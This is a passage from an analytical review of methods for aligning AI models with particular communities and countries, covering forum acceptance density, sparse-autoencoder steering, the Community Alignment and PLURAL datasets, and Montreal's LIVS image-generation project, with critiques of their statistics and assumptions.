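| Conflict, VK | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

The 80.7% on VK is the highest figure in the table, but it is one of the least informative because Pythia's original training text was mostly English. Almost any training on millions of Russian posts should make it better at replying on a Russian forum. Plain fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it uses the same posts, and the density-trained model beat it 55.3% of the time. The comparison with prompting is also easy to win. The paper describes the base model as instruction-tuned, but the standard Pythia-2.8B only continues text, and a current model would probably make much better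 use of the examples.

The Russian experiment may have another weakness, which is that its encoder was built for English. Gerard and Volkova say that they estimated density on VK as they had on Reddit, which implies that they used the same encoder. The two alternatives they tried on Reddit changed accuracy by only one or two points, but those are English encoders too. If an encoder represents Russian poorly, the distances between replies may depend more on shared names and spellings than on meaning. The gain over fine-tuning was about as small in the English groups, so the encoder can't fully explain the small gain in Russian. Repeating the experiment with a multilingual encoder would help show how much it matters.

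The paper gives the result of the comparison with plain fine-tuning on Reddit as 58.8% in the text and 53.8% in the table. The text also reports p < 0.001, which fits 58.8%, whereas 53.8% with the table's margin of 3.1 points would give a p-value of about 0.02. One figure is presumably a typing error, but the paper doesn't show which.

Human experts checked 200 examples, 50 from each community, with three experts per community. The judges' combined verdict matched the expert majority in 78.4% of cases overall and 82.0% on VK, though the VK figure has a margin of error of about 11 points because it rests on 50 examples. The experts agreed with each other only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is useful to check the judges in each language because LLM judges are less reliable in some languages than in others.

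But the experts compared a model's reply with one from a real member, while the caption of the results table describes a comparison between two models. Judges that agree with experts on the first kind of comparison might not agree with them on the second. The paper also doesn't report how often the experts preferred the density-trained model, only how often the judges matched the experts. The judges disagreed with the expert majority in about a fifth of cases, so a slight preference for one style, shared by the judges, could explain a five-point advantage.

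Gerard and Volkova describe one failure in detail. Members of an eating-disorder group were discussing whether to buy semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own version. A real member with medical training warned that nobody could guarantee its safety. The model generated two candidates. One was a supposed pharmacist asking whether there was a shortage, and the other was a definition of the keto diet. Both were far from anything the group had accepted, but the method still ranked the keto definition higher, and DPO would have trained on that pair. Developers could discard pairs in which both densities are very low, but they would need to choose a cutoff without labels.

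### When acceptance is not endorsement

A reply can stay up because no moderator saw it, and it can attract attention because people disagree with it. Even real approval comes only from those who take part, so people who only read, or who left because they disliked the group's habits, don't affect the density, although a model trained on it may later answer them. Moderators and very active members affect the density most. Organised groups can flood a forum with likes and reposts, and a forum about a war is an obvious target.

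Members of an eating-disorder group may accept advice that makes them more ill, and density training would reproduce that advice as readily as it reproduces sympathy. *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental-health forum whose members decide to put a warning on posts that describe past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now. Both kinds of post would use much the same vocabulary, so an encoder might place them close together, and the density estimate would then miss the rule that matters most to the members.

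The problem extends to questions of fact. In the steak example, the method worked as designed and chose the false answer. Stanford warns that the preferred comment in its dataset is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments cite no source, with r/askhistorians as an exception. It also warns that, because of the bandwagon effect, vote totals may differ from what independent voters would produce. Goyal and colleagues give a similar caution about their own Reddit labels. A forum reader can see that a comment has 900 upvotes and treat it as a popular opinion, but a model trained on such comments may state the same opinion as fact, with no sign of where it came from. The model would then argue for the majority view even when a user's unpopular view is correct.

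A developer might do better to let the community decide tone, format and what kind of evidence an answer needs, and to check factual claims another way. The developer could also reward the model for mentioning that a claim is disputed, whichever side the community takes. Gerard and Volkova do not test either idea.

They accept most of the objection. They describe acceptance density as a record of how a community behaves, not a standard for how it should behave, and say that bad norms have to be corrected outside the method, by filtering the data or adding safety measures afterwards. They rule out using the method across a whole platform. Before anyone deploys it in a community, they ask for openness about how data is used, ways to give feedback and opt out, monitoring for drift and, for sensitive groups, consultation with those affected. They would use it only for analysis where consent and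 governance are missing. They defend the method on the grounds that the usual alternative, asking outsiders to define what is appropriate, can also misrepresent a community.

That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it leaves few communities where the method can be used. Gerard and Volkova say that small, polarised, fast-changing or harmful communities still need explicit human supervision. Discussions of an ongoing war are likely to be polarised and to change quickly, and some eating-disorder groups have harmful norms. The method was designed for communities that can't supply labels, but an outsider would also find it hardest to notice there that the method had learned the wrong thing.

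Zent and colleagues would begin with what communities have deliberately written down, such as rules, wikis and discussions about moderation. These texts often give reasons, and members can sometimes contest them. Researchers could read them before asking anyone for time, then bring the model's outputs to the forum for debate. Two of the forums in the Reddit test, r/AskHistorians and r/ChangeMyView, have published guidelines for researchers that cover data collection and privacy. However, a few moderators may have drafted a community's rules, and Zent and colleagues acknowledge that such documents do not always come from a democratic process. Their position paper uses hypothetical cases, so it has no measurements to compare with the density results.

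### Fifty labelled samples instead

Another option is to ask for a small number of explicit judgements. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, steered models with about 50 annotated samples and no further training. The feedback consisted of written comments, such as a lawyer's note on why a post counts as hate speech.

The method edits activations, but it first passes them through a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, which tend to be easier to interpret. For each sample, Luo and colleagues run the model once with the comment in the prompt and once without it, and take the difference. The average difference is the steering vector for annotator $a$:

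$$s_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathrm{enc}\big(f_l(x_i \mid c_a)\big) - \mathrm{enc}\big(f_l(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $x_i$ is the text of a sample and $c_a$ is the annotator's comment. The function $f_l$ gives the model's activations at layer $l$, and $\mathrm{enc}$ is the autoencoder's encoding of those activations. New texts have no comment, so the researchers add the vector $s_a$ to the encoded activations as a substitute.

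They tested this on two models with three tasks: predicting how people in different countries answer survey questions, detecting hate speech under legal definitions, and detecting misinformation with legal consequences. The survey task is scored by the distance between predicted and real answers, so lower is better. The other two use F1 scores from 0 to 100, which are higher when a model finds more of the relevant posts and wrongly flags fewer others.

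| Task | Model | No feedback | Three examples in the prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (distance) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.345 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Survey answers (distance) | Gemma 2 9B | 0.414 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Hate speech (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3 | 33.0 | 30.4 |
| Hate speech (F1) | Gemma 2 9B | 36.8 | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Misinformation (F1) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
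| Misinformation (F1) | Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 5.1 | 17.8 |

The results in the table are more mixed than the consistent improvement Luo and colleagues describe. Steering made Gemma much worse at detecting hate speech, and both models did better on that task with three examples in the prompt than with steering. With ten examples, Llama scored 53.8. The researchers suspect that hate speech has surface patterns that a model can copy from examples without understanding the policy.

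Steering did reduce Llama's false alarms on both legal tasks, which matters to a moderator who has to read everything a system flags. But under four of the five hate-speech policies tested, only about 22% of the posts that the steered Llama flagged were hate speech. Luo and colleagues conclude that the vectors did not improve the model's understanding of the task. They also found that steering produced more nonsensical output, and they did not test how well it works when annotators are inconsistent. The method requires an autoencoder already trained for the model, and training a new one would probably cost more than fine-tuning the model.

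No one has compared the two approaches on the same community, and they use different information. Density requires no new feedback because it uses existing posts, but it only measures what is usual. A written comment can explain why a post is acceptable or whether a claim is true, and the annotators' notes for the misinformation task included sources. A developer could also check density by asking members to choose the reply they endorse in each of 50 pairs and seeing whether density ranks the same replies higher. At an accuracy of 65%, the margin of error would be about 13 points, so this test could show that density beats guessing but not that it beats a method scoring 55%.

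## Preferences collected country by country

A country has no single forum whose posts researchers can learn from, so researchers who want to steer a model towards a country's preferences usually recruit a sample of residents, show them several answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The residents can only choose among the answers they are shown, and a language model normally wrote all of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when those answers are too alike and introduces Community Alignment, a dataset built to avoid the problem.

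### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

To compare the values of people and models, the researchers used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions). In a pilot with about 200 people per country, which included some free-text answers, these dimensions separated people's preferences especially well.

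For the main study, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for productivity tips, with four short answers to each. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four. One was its default answer, and the researchers picked the other three so that two took opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. Translators translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, but dropped a few requests that did not transfer, such as one about an American university entrance exam. Locally written requests would avoid this problem.

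About 70% of the requests concerned the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions. On the first, a traditional answer counts as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1. A participant's score is the average of their chosen answers, so someone who picks two traditional answers and one balanced answer scores 0.17. The second dimension works the same way, from survival at 0 to self-expression at 1.

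The 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer people had seen each one fell on. On answers the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4o agreed with their labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

In all five countries, people's scores centred on the balanced midpoint and spread in every direction. The models' English answers were almost all both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring models on both dimensions. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's English introduction to a paper on Wikipedia mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version mentioned neutrality, accuracy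 and saving time.

Part of the human spread is probably noise. Each participant saw about seven requests on each of the two dimensions, and the main analysis leaves out those where the participant picked the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. An American's score therefore depends on about three choices per dimension, while a model's score averages over about 20 requests and varies much less by chance. If everyone had made three choices per dimension at random among the three remaining answers, about 40% would have scored at or above the midpoint on both dimensions. That is close to the reported 41%, provided the lowest model scores are near the midpoint. People were surely not choosing at random, but we can't tell from the 41% figure how far from random they were. Checking whether two halves of each person's choices agree would give a better idea.

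Participants also often chose the default answer in Italy (53% of the time), France (51%), Brazil (45%) and India (35%). Choosing at random among the four answers would give 25%. So the models' usual style suits many people, and it seems to suit Americans best. But even in the United States, participants chose a different answer 39% of the time.

### How similar answers hide a preference

The evidence about the candidate answers is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's score. Most preference datasets use temperature sampling, in which a model answers the same prompt several times independently, with some randomness in its choice of words. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained any traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

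Independent sampling is an inefficient way to find a rare answer. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four answers has a $1 - 0.96^4$, or 15%, chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers, far more than anyone would read before choosing.

Suppose someone asks whether to take a job abroad when their parents are getting old. In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups choose first among four independently sampled answers, then among four that the model had to make different from one another.

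| Candidate set | Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Take the job and call home every week | 26 | 24 |
| Independent | Take the job and visit when you can | 25 | 26 |
| Independent | Take the job, because video calls make distance easier | 24 | 25 |
| Independent | Take the job, because such chances are rare | 25 | 25 |
| Different | Take the job | 60 | 10 |
| Different | Go for a year and then decide | 20 | 15 |
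| Different | Look for a similar job near home | 15 | 25 |
| Different | Stay, because your parents need you | 5 | 50 |

With the first set, the two groups look the same because every answer, preferred or rejected, recommends leaving. DPO on group B's votes could therefore teach a model something about phrasing but nothing about family duty. More voters wouldn't help, because respondents can't select a viewpoint missing from the candidates, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Storing each voter's community helps when opposed votes are pooled, but it can't recover a preference that the data doesn't contain.

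Negatively correlated sampling generates the candidates so that one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four in one reply, so each answer can differ from the ones before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither dimension.

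When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o's four independent answers all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the task the user was putting off, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. But people can still choose only from what the model generates, so if it leaves out a view that matters to some group, that group can't choose it.

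### The measured gain from different candidates

Zhang and colleagues reused the prompts from PRISM to measure how much the candidates matter for training. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from many countries supplied its ratings, and each rating is linked to a profile of the rater. They chose PRISM for its demographically balanced annotators and its conversations about values. Its original answers also came from 21 models, so it should have been a favourable case for the usual method.

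They prepared three versions of the dataset: one with independent answers from Llama-3.3-70B, one with the original answers from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated answers from Llama-3.3-70B. They then chose a target value, and the GPT-4o judge picked the answer in each set that best expressed it. After training on 5,463 prompts, they had the same judge compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 608 other prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained Llama-3.3-70B won when they fine-tuned it on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. A score of 50 would mean no movement towards the target.

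| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

Adding 20 more models to the pool gained at most about three points, while changing the instruction given to a single model gained between 13 and 32. Even the values that models already tend to express became easier to learn, because an answer expressing them could now be preferred over a contrasting one.

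The new candidates also improved fine-tuning without DPO and a reinforcement learning method. Putting ten preferred answers in the prompt helped less. With negatively correlated examples in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached 58.5% on traditional values and 53.0% on survival values. The only exception to the general improvement was prompting the smaller Llama 3.1 8B towards survival values, which scored lower with negatively correlated examples (42.8%) than with the original PRISM answers (49.4%).

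The GPT-4o judge supplied the training labels and also scored the results, so no human preferences went into this experiment. The researchers defend this design because it keeps everything constant except the candidates, which makes the comparison between columns convincing. But a win rate of 82% means that the model learned what the judge labels as traditional values. The judge's labels matched hand labels on 86% of comparisons for that dimension and 78% for the other.

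The judge may also reward a model for saying that it holds a value. When asked whether organic food is better than genetically modified food, a model steered towards secular-rational values opened with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and described itself as a critical thinker. A user with secular-rational values might find this irritating. The researchers' instruction for the released dataset forbids such openings. They also accept that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they tested only two dimensions of value.

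### What the Community Alignment dataset contains

Zhang and colleagues then collected choices from real people in two waves in 2025. Annotators in the same five countries first judged prepared prompts and then wrote their own, continuing each conversation for two to four turns. At the first turn they saw three negatively correlated answers and the default one, and at later turns all four answers were negatively correlated.

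| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median conversations per annotator | 6 | 26 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

In each Community Alignment comparison, an annotator chooses one of four answers. This gives three preference pairs, each ranking the chosen answer above one of the others, so the dataset contains roughly 700,000 pairs. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The annotators do not seem to favour flattery, since *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that they chose more agreeable answers about as often as less agreeable ones.

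The overlap between annotators is the most unusual feature. When each prompt has one annotator, two people's choices may differ because of their tastes or because they saw different questions. When ten people choose among the same four answers, a researcher can see whether they agree. If six choose one answer and four choose another, a model that always gives the first will disappoint four of them, and the researcher can train it to offer both or to ask a question first. Researchers can also apply several voting rules to the same choices to see when the rules select different answers, and test whether a model predicts the share of people who choose each answer, which is harder than predicting the winner.

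Ten people are still too few to estimate a country's split on any one prompt, though patterns across hundreds of prompts would be more reliable. The range of subjects is a more serious limit. Ten people saw the same set of answers only for prepared prompts, and the instruction for writing those excluded politics, physical and mental health, misinformation and human rights. Annotators could raise politics and religion in their own prompts, but ten people didn't see the same answers to those. So the data show disagreement most clearly on milder subjects, such as travel plans and product recommendations.

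### PLURAL and its survey-based training pairs

Community Alignment required paid annotators, audits and a second round of recruitment, and it covers five countries. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tried to reach more countries by starting from the existing Integrated Values Survey. That survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. PLURAL's first release uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the national mix of sex, age and education.

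The survey's questions form 59 groups, and the researchers kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing. They left out questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often someone attends religious services. Two coders labelled the groups independently and agreed on about 80% of them.

A language model then turned each respondent's answers into training data in two steps:

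1. The model received a respondent's demographic details and their answers to one group of questions. It invented five situations in which such a person might ask for advice. For each situation it wrote a short answer that fitted the survey responses and another that took a contrasting position.
2. The model expanded both answers into the longer form that people expect from an assistant, without changing their positions.

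In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred answer is not to join, and to report the danger through official channels. The researchers rotated among GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to avoid copying the tendencies of a single model. They kept everything in English so that language differences wouldn't obscure how values differ.

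This procedure guarantees that the two answers in a pair disagree about something, which gives PLURAL a different way to avoid near-identical candidates. But no respondent saw either answer. Each preference pair records a model's prediction of what someone would prefer, based on what they told an interviewer, and people do not always want from an assistant what they endorse in a survey. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions explained little of the difference between countries when the questions were everyday requests, even though they separate countries well in the survey they came from.

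Agarwal and colleagues read 50 of the generated examples and found that 49 were faithful to the respondent's values. Other failures mostly involved details of setting, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons, but the method it describes yields 410,000 (2,000 people × 41 groups × 5 situations). The sizes of the training sets for individual countries are consistent with the lower figure.

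### Training an adaptor for each country

An adaptor is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen. Agarwal and colleagues used a common form called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$ in the model, training learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, equal to 2 in this case. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the researchers' settings, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the two together contain about 131,000. A developer can therefore keep one large model and load a different small adaptor for each country.

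The researchers trained adaptors for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, applying DPO to Llama 3.1 8B with one country's pairs at a time. They tested the results against GLOBE, a separate study that scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, including attitudes to hierarchy, planning and competition. For each dimension, the model answered 100 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini rated its answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap between the model's mean ratings and the country's scores:

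$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\lvert \hat{\mu}_d - \mu_d\rvert$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the model's mean rating on dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ is the country's score. For India, the error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, a reduction of 27.7%. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%, and giving it the country's nine scores often did no better than giving it no information about the country. Prompting did poorly here, although it did well in other comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current one might use the scores better.

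The survey answers seem to help beyond the general benefit of training on Indian scenarios. When the researchers replaced the respondents with invented Indian personas and kept the rest of the method, the error fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for a PLURAL sample of about the same size.

GLOBE has its own weakness as a target because its respondents were middle managers. The fit also worsened on one dimension, humane orientation, and hardly changed on gender egalitarianism. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training limited the change on gender egalitarianism, since matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. PLURAL includes such positions wherever respondents held them, along with the view that bribery can be justified.

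### How PLURAL compares with Community Alignment

India and Brazil appear in both datasets, so the researchers also trained adaptors for them on Community Alignment. They kept only prompts that annotators had written themselves, because annotators had been instructed to write about subjects that mattered to them. On the GLOBE measure, the Community Alignment adaptor scored moderately better than the untrained model for India but no better for Brazil.

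Seventy-two people from the two countries read pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and chose the answer more typical of values commonly held in their country.

| | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| PLURAL training pairs | 18,096 | 18,157 |
| Community Alignment training pairs | 53,988 | 32,648 |
| Estimated chance of preferring the PLURAL adaptor | 62% | 52% |

The result for India is statistically significant, but the result for Brazil and the combined estimate of 57% are not. PLURAL therefore has a modest advantage only in India, with a third as many training pairs.

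The row counts overstate how much more data Community Alignment has than PLURAL. If the researchers turned each choice among four answers into three pairs, as the dataset's structure suggests, India's 53,988 pairs come from about 18,000 human choices, almost exactly the number of PLURAL pairs. Brazil's come from about 11,000. Pairs that share a chosen answer carry less information than pairs from separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues are still right that PLURAL didn't win by having more data.

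PLURAL may also have had a language advantage, because its training data are in English, like the published examples of the test. Community Alignment's Brazilian annotators wrote in Portuguese, and the paper doesn't mention translation when describing how their data were prepared. An adaptor trained on Portuguese conversations may transfer poorly to English dilemmas, which could explain some of the disappointing result for Brazil. Also testing both adaptors in Portuguese would separate the effect of language from the effect of the data.

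The two datasets also record different things. Community Alignment asked annotators to judge by their own preferences and ignore what others might value, while the test asked what is typical of a country. PLURAL's survey questions are closer to that test. The researchers also used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This makes a difference easier to detect with few evaluators, but it means the 62% doesn't describe ordinary conversation.

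Judging by their comments, some evaluators seem to have responded to local details as well as to values. In a scenario about a family reunion, the untrained model suggested a recurring date and the PLURAL adaptor suggested a WhatsApp group. One evaluator called the second answer "quintessentially Indian". The WhatsApp detail probably came from the models that wrote the training data, since the survey questions are about values, not messaging apps.

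The adaptors also resemble each other far more than the countries do. On the GLOBE dimensions, the average distance was 0.494 between two countries' profiles and 0.089 between their adaptors, or about 18% as much. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone kept 23% of the distance after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the training method causes some of the loss. Disagreement within each country may also contribute. If two Indian respondents give opposite answers about family and work, their pairs pull the adaptor in opposite directions, unless the prompt reveals who is asking.

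Because the adaptors are so similar, part of each improvement could come from a shift that would suit many countries. The researchers partly guarded against this by repeating the test on two models from another family for Brazil, which is further than India from the global average. In that test, the error fell by only 6% to 7%. Scoring the Indian adaptor against Japan's profile and the Japanese one against India's would be a more direct check, similar to the one Kumar and colleagues ran when they gave their model the name of the wrong subreddit. Agarwal and colleagues don't report this comparison.

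### Is a country a community?

Researchers can group any sample's feedback by country, but a country's people form a community only if they share norms. Whether they do depends on the country and the subject.

Values differ between countries. Using only survey answers, Agarwal and colleagues could identify which of five countries a respondent came from with 89% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The five countries were India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, which are far apart, and neighbouring countries would be harder to distinguish. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) measured how closely language models match the values of individuals in Europe. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in that match as their social and demographic characteristics did, and differences in the make-up of national populations did not account for the gaps between countries.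 Nationality is therefore informative, but on its own it misses at least as much as it captures.

Some countries also have several cultures. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates these from countries with one culture, and finds that in most areas, rewording a question changes models' answers less when they simulate the countries with several. This could mean that models portray countries more uniformly when their people have less in common. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses country as a proxy for culture and acknowledges that this hides the diversity within each country. Its method would also work with regions or language groups as labels, but the available data was organized by country.

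A national sample can leave out many of a country's languages, as it did in India. Community Alignment assigned its 1,192 Indian annotators to Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. About a quarter of them described themselves as Dravidian, a group whose home languages are usually Tamil, Telugu, Kannada or Malayalam, and none of those languages appears in the dataset. A Tamil speaker's answers in English count towards the Indian average, but they don't show how she would want a model to write in Tamil. By comparison, the 68 Indians who evaluated PLURAL listed twelve languages between them.

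All of the annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company that recruited them had to check their explanations. So although 66% of the comparisons came from non-English conversations, people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese could not take part. In the Indian sample, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had at least a post-secondary qualification. Zhang and colleagues recruited more people from under-represented groups and selected a subset of 775 Indians whose age, sex and ethnicity are close to their targets. They could not balance education, and warn against treating any of the subsets as fully representative.

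PLURAL's source survey interviews people face to face in widely spoken languages, so it reaches people that an online platform misses. But 100 respondents per country are too few to represent minorities well. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about five people in the sample. A group of 1%, which in India means some 14 million people, would have nobody in more than a third of random samples of that size. The researchers matched the samples on sex, age and education but not on region, religion or language. PRISM spans 75 countries but has far fewer participants outside the West, with nine from India, nine from Japan and one each from Brazil and Malaysia.

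Even with a perfect national sample, a developer would still have to decide when to use the average. One Japanese evaluator told Agarwal and colleagues that Japanese society stresses harmony, but that individual expression mattered more to them personally. An adaptor that accurately followed the national tendency would still misjudge this person's values. The researchers asked every evaluator which answer fitted their own values and which was typical of their country, but they report only the second result, so readers can't tell how often the two differ.

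Both datasets keep each person's responses separate, so a developer doesn't have to group them by country. To test whether country is a useful grouping, a researcher could train a model to predict held-out choices with no information about the annotator, then with the country alone, and then with language, region or education added. In Kumar and colleagues' simpler version of this test, a forum's name improved prediction only slightly. If a country's name adds as little, and a person's earlier choices add more, the developer would do better to group people by what they choose.

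## Montreal residents and an image generator

Researchers chose the questions and value dimensions that the national samples responded to. A project in Montreal first asked residents what they wanted to judge. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations to steer Stable Diffusion XL towards pictures of public spaces that local people would find inclusive. Stable Diffusion XL generates images from text and is not a vision-language model.

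### From 634 ideas to six criteria

The researchers contacted 100 organisations, including neighbourhood councils, disability charities, faith groups and youth networks. In six workshops, 28 participants looked at 16 images of existing public spaces, two at a time, and described their reactions. This produced 634 concepts, such as lighting, seating and multilingual signs. The team merged them into 35, which participants ranked and refined in another workshop and 34 interviews. Six criteria remained: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Mushkani (2026) writes in his doctoral dissertation, *The urban right to AI*, that participants' judgements of importance counted for more than how often a concept came up. This protects needs that few people have, such as tactile paving for blind pedestrians.

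Residents, computer scientists and urban architects then wrote 440 prompts together, and GPT-4o wrote about 2,910 more. Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 pictures for each prompt. The team kept the four that were least alike according to CLIP, a model that can measure image similarity. Like negatively correlated sampling, this gives people more distinct options, but it selects among finished pictures rather than changing how the generator makes them. It also doesn't ensure that the pictures differ in features such as ramps, since they may differ in light and style instead.

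Eighteen participants compared the pictures in pairs. For each pair they saw three of the six criteria, drawn at random, each with a slider from −1 (strong preference for the left picture) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strong preference for the right). Pilot testers had found six criteria tiring, and the extra sliders left less room for the images. The participants made 42,235 comparisons. The researchers kept 37,710 after cleaning the data and used 35,510 of those for training.

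### Turning three sliders into one preference

DPO needs one preferred and one rejected picture in each pair. Mushkani and colleagues therefore kept only which way each slider pointed and took a majority vote across the criteria shown. In this invented example, a wheelchair user compares a square that has a ramp (left) with a prettier one that has steps (right).

| Criterion shown | Slider | Direction |
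|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | −0.9 | Left |
| Comfort | +0.2 | Right |
| Invitingness | +0.1 | Right |
| Training label | | Right |

The label favours the steps even though her average, −0.2, favours the ramp. The random choice of criteria can also determine the label. If she prefers the left picture on three of the six criteria and the right one on the other three, ten of the 20 possible draws produce each label.

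Neutral votes didn't affect training. The annotators' instructions included a warning that centre positions "provide no distinct preference data", which may have discouraged some people from using them.

The researchers then trained the generator with Diffusion-DPO for 1,500 steps of 64 pairs each, or about 2.7 passes through the data. They also trained versions that each used a single criterion, but published only example pictures from these versions.

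### How often residents preferred the tuned model

At a later workshop, 25 residents compared pictures from the tuned model and the original. They preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. The first paper gives a total of 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) uses the 2,100 figure. The tuned model therefore won 33.3% of all comparisons, or 70% of those in which residents expressed a preference. The 70% figure excludes the neutral responses, which made up more than half of the total.

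The published margin of error on the 70% is about 3 percentage points, but it treats every comparison as independent. Each resident supplied 84 comparisons on average, so the real uncertainty is larger. Two participants who joined after the main workshops showed no clear preference for either model. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that the two had missed the discussions in which the others developed the criteria. Two people are too few to establish this, but if it held more widely, the model would have learned the preferences of the project's participants rather than those of Montreal residents generally.

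Neutral votes probably depend more on the task than on how much the tuning changed the pictures, because they followed a similar pattern in the training comparisons, where the original model had made both pictures. Mushkani finds that they were more common when the pictures looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion required information that a picture doesn't contain. Prompts written by people led to fewer neutral votes than those written by GPT-4o.

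The tuned model did best on criteria with more training votes, such as comfort and invitingness, while inclusivity and diversity drew more neutral votes. Mushkani and colleagues conclude that more data may help. However, every criterion had the same chance of appearing, and inclusivity collected fewer clear votes because people found it harder to judge, since a feeling of belonging isn't visible in a picture the way a bench is. How visible a criterion is could therefore explain both how many clear votes it received and how much the model improved on it. Training on equal numbers of votes per criterion would help test this.

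Residents also disagree about how inclusive real streets are. In one experiment in Mushkani's dissertation, people ranked street images on 12 criteria. Their agreement was near zero or negative on whether a street was inclusive or practical, and higher on some more visual qualities. In a related rating experiment, group discussion reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Poor image quality explained some of the disagreement, but people still disagreed about inclusivity when the image quality was good.

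Montreal annotators with mobility difficulties tended to score generated pictures lower for accessibility and safety. Some of them favoured the tuned model more than others did, but one participant with a disability favoured it less. The study had too few annotators to reliably separate differences between groups from differences between individuals.

### What a vote on a picture leaves open

A written description of a square can leave out the weather and the passers-by, but a picture has to show some weather and, if anyone is there, particular people. Suppose a person's reward for a picture is a weighted sum of its attributes. Bradley-Terry then gives

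$$P(\text{left preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,(a_k^{\text{left}} - a_k^{\text{right}})\Big)$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the picture has attribute $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is how much the person cares about it. If the left picture has benches and trees, the right has neither, and 80% of people choose the left, the two weights must add up to about 1.4. The vote fits people who care only about benches (1.4 and 0), people who care only about trees (0 and 1.4) and people who care equally about both (0.7 and 0.7). More votes on the same pair don't help. Researchers need other pairs in which benches appear without trees.

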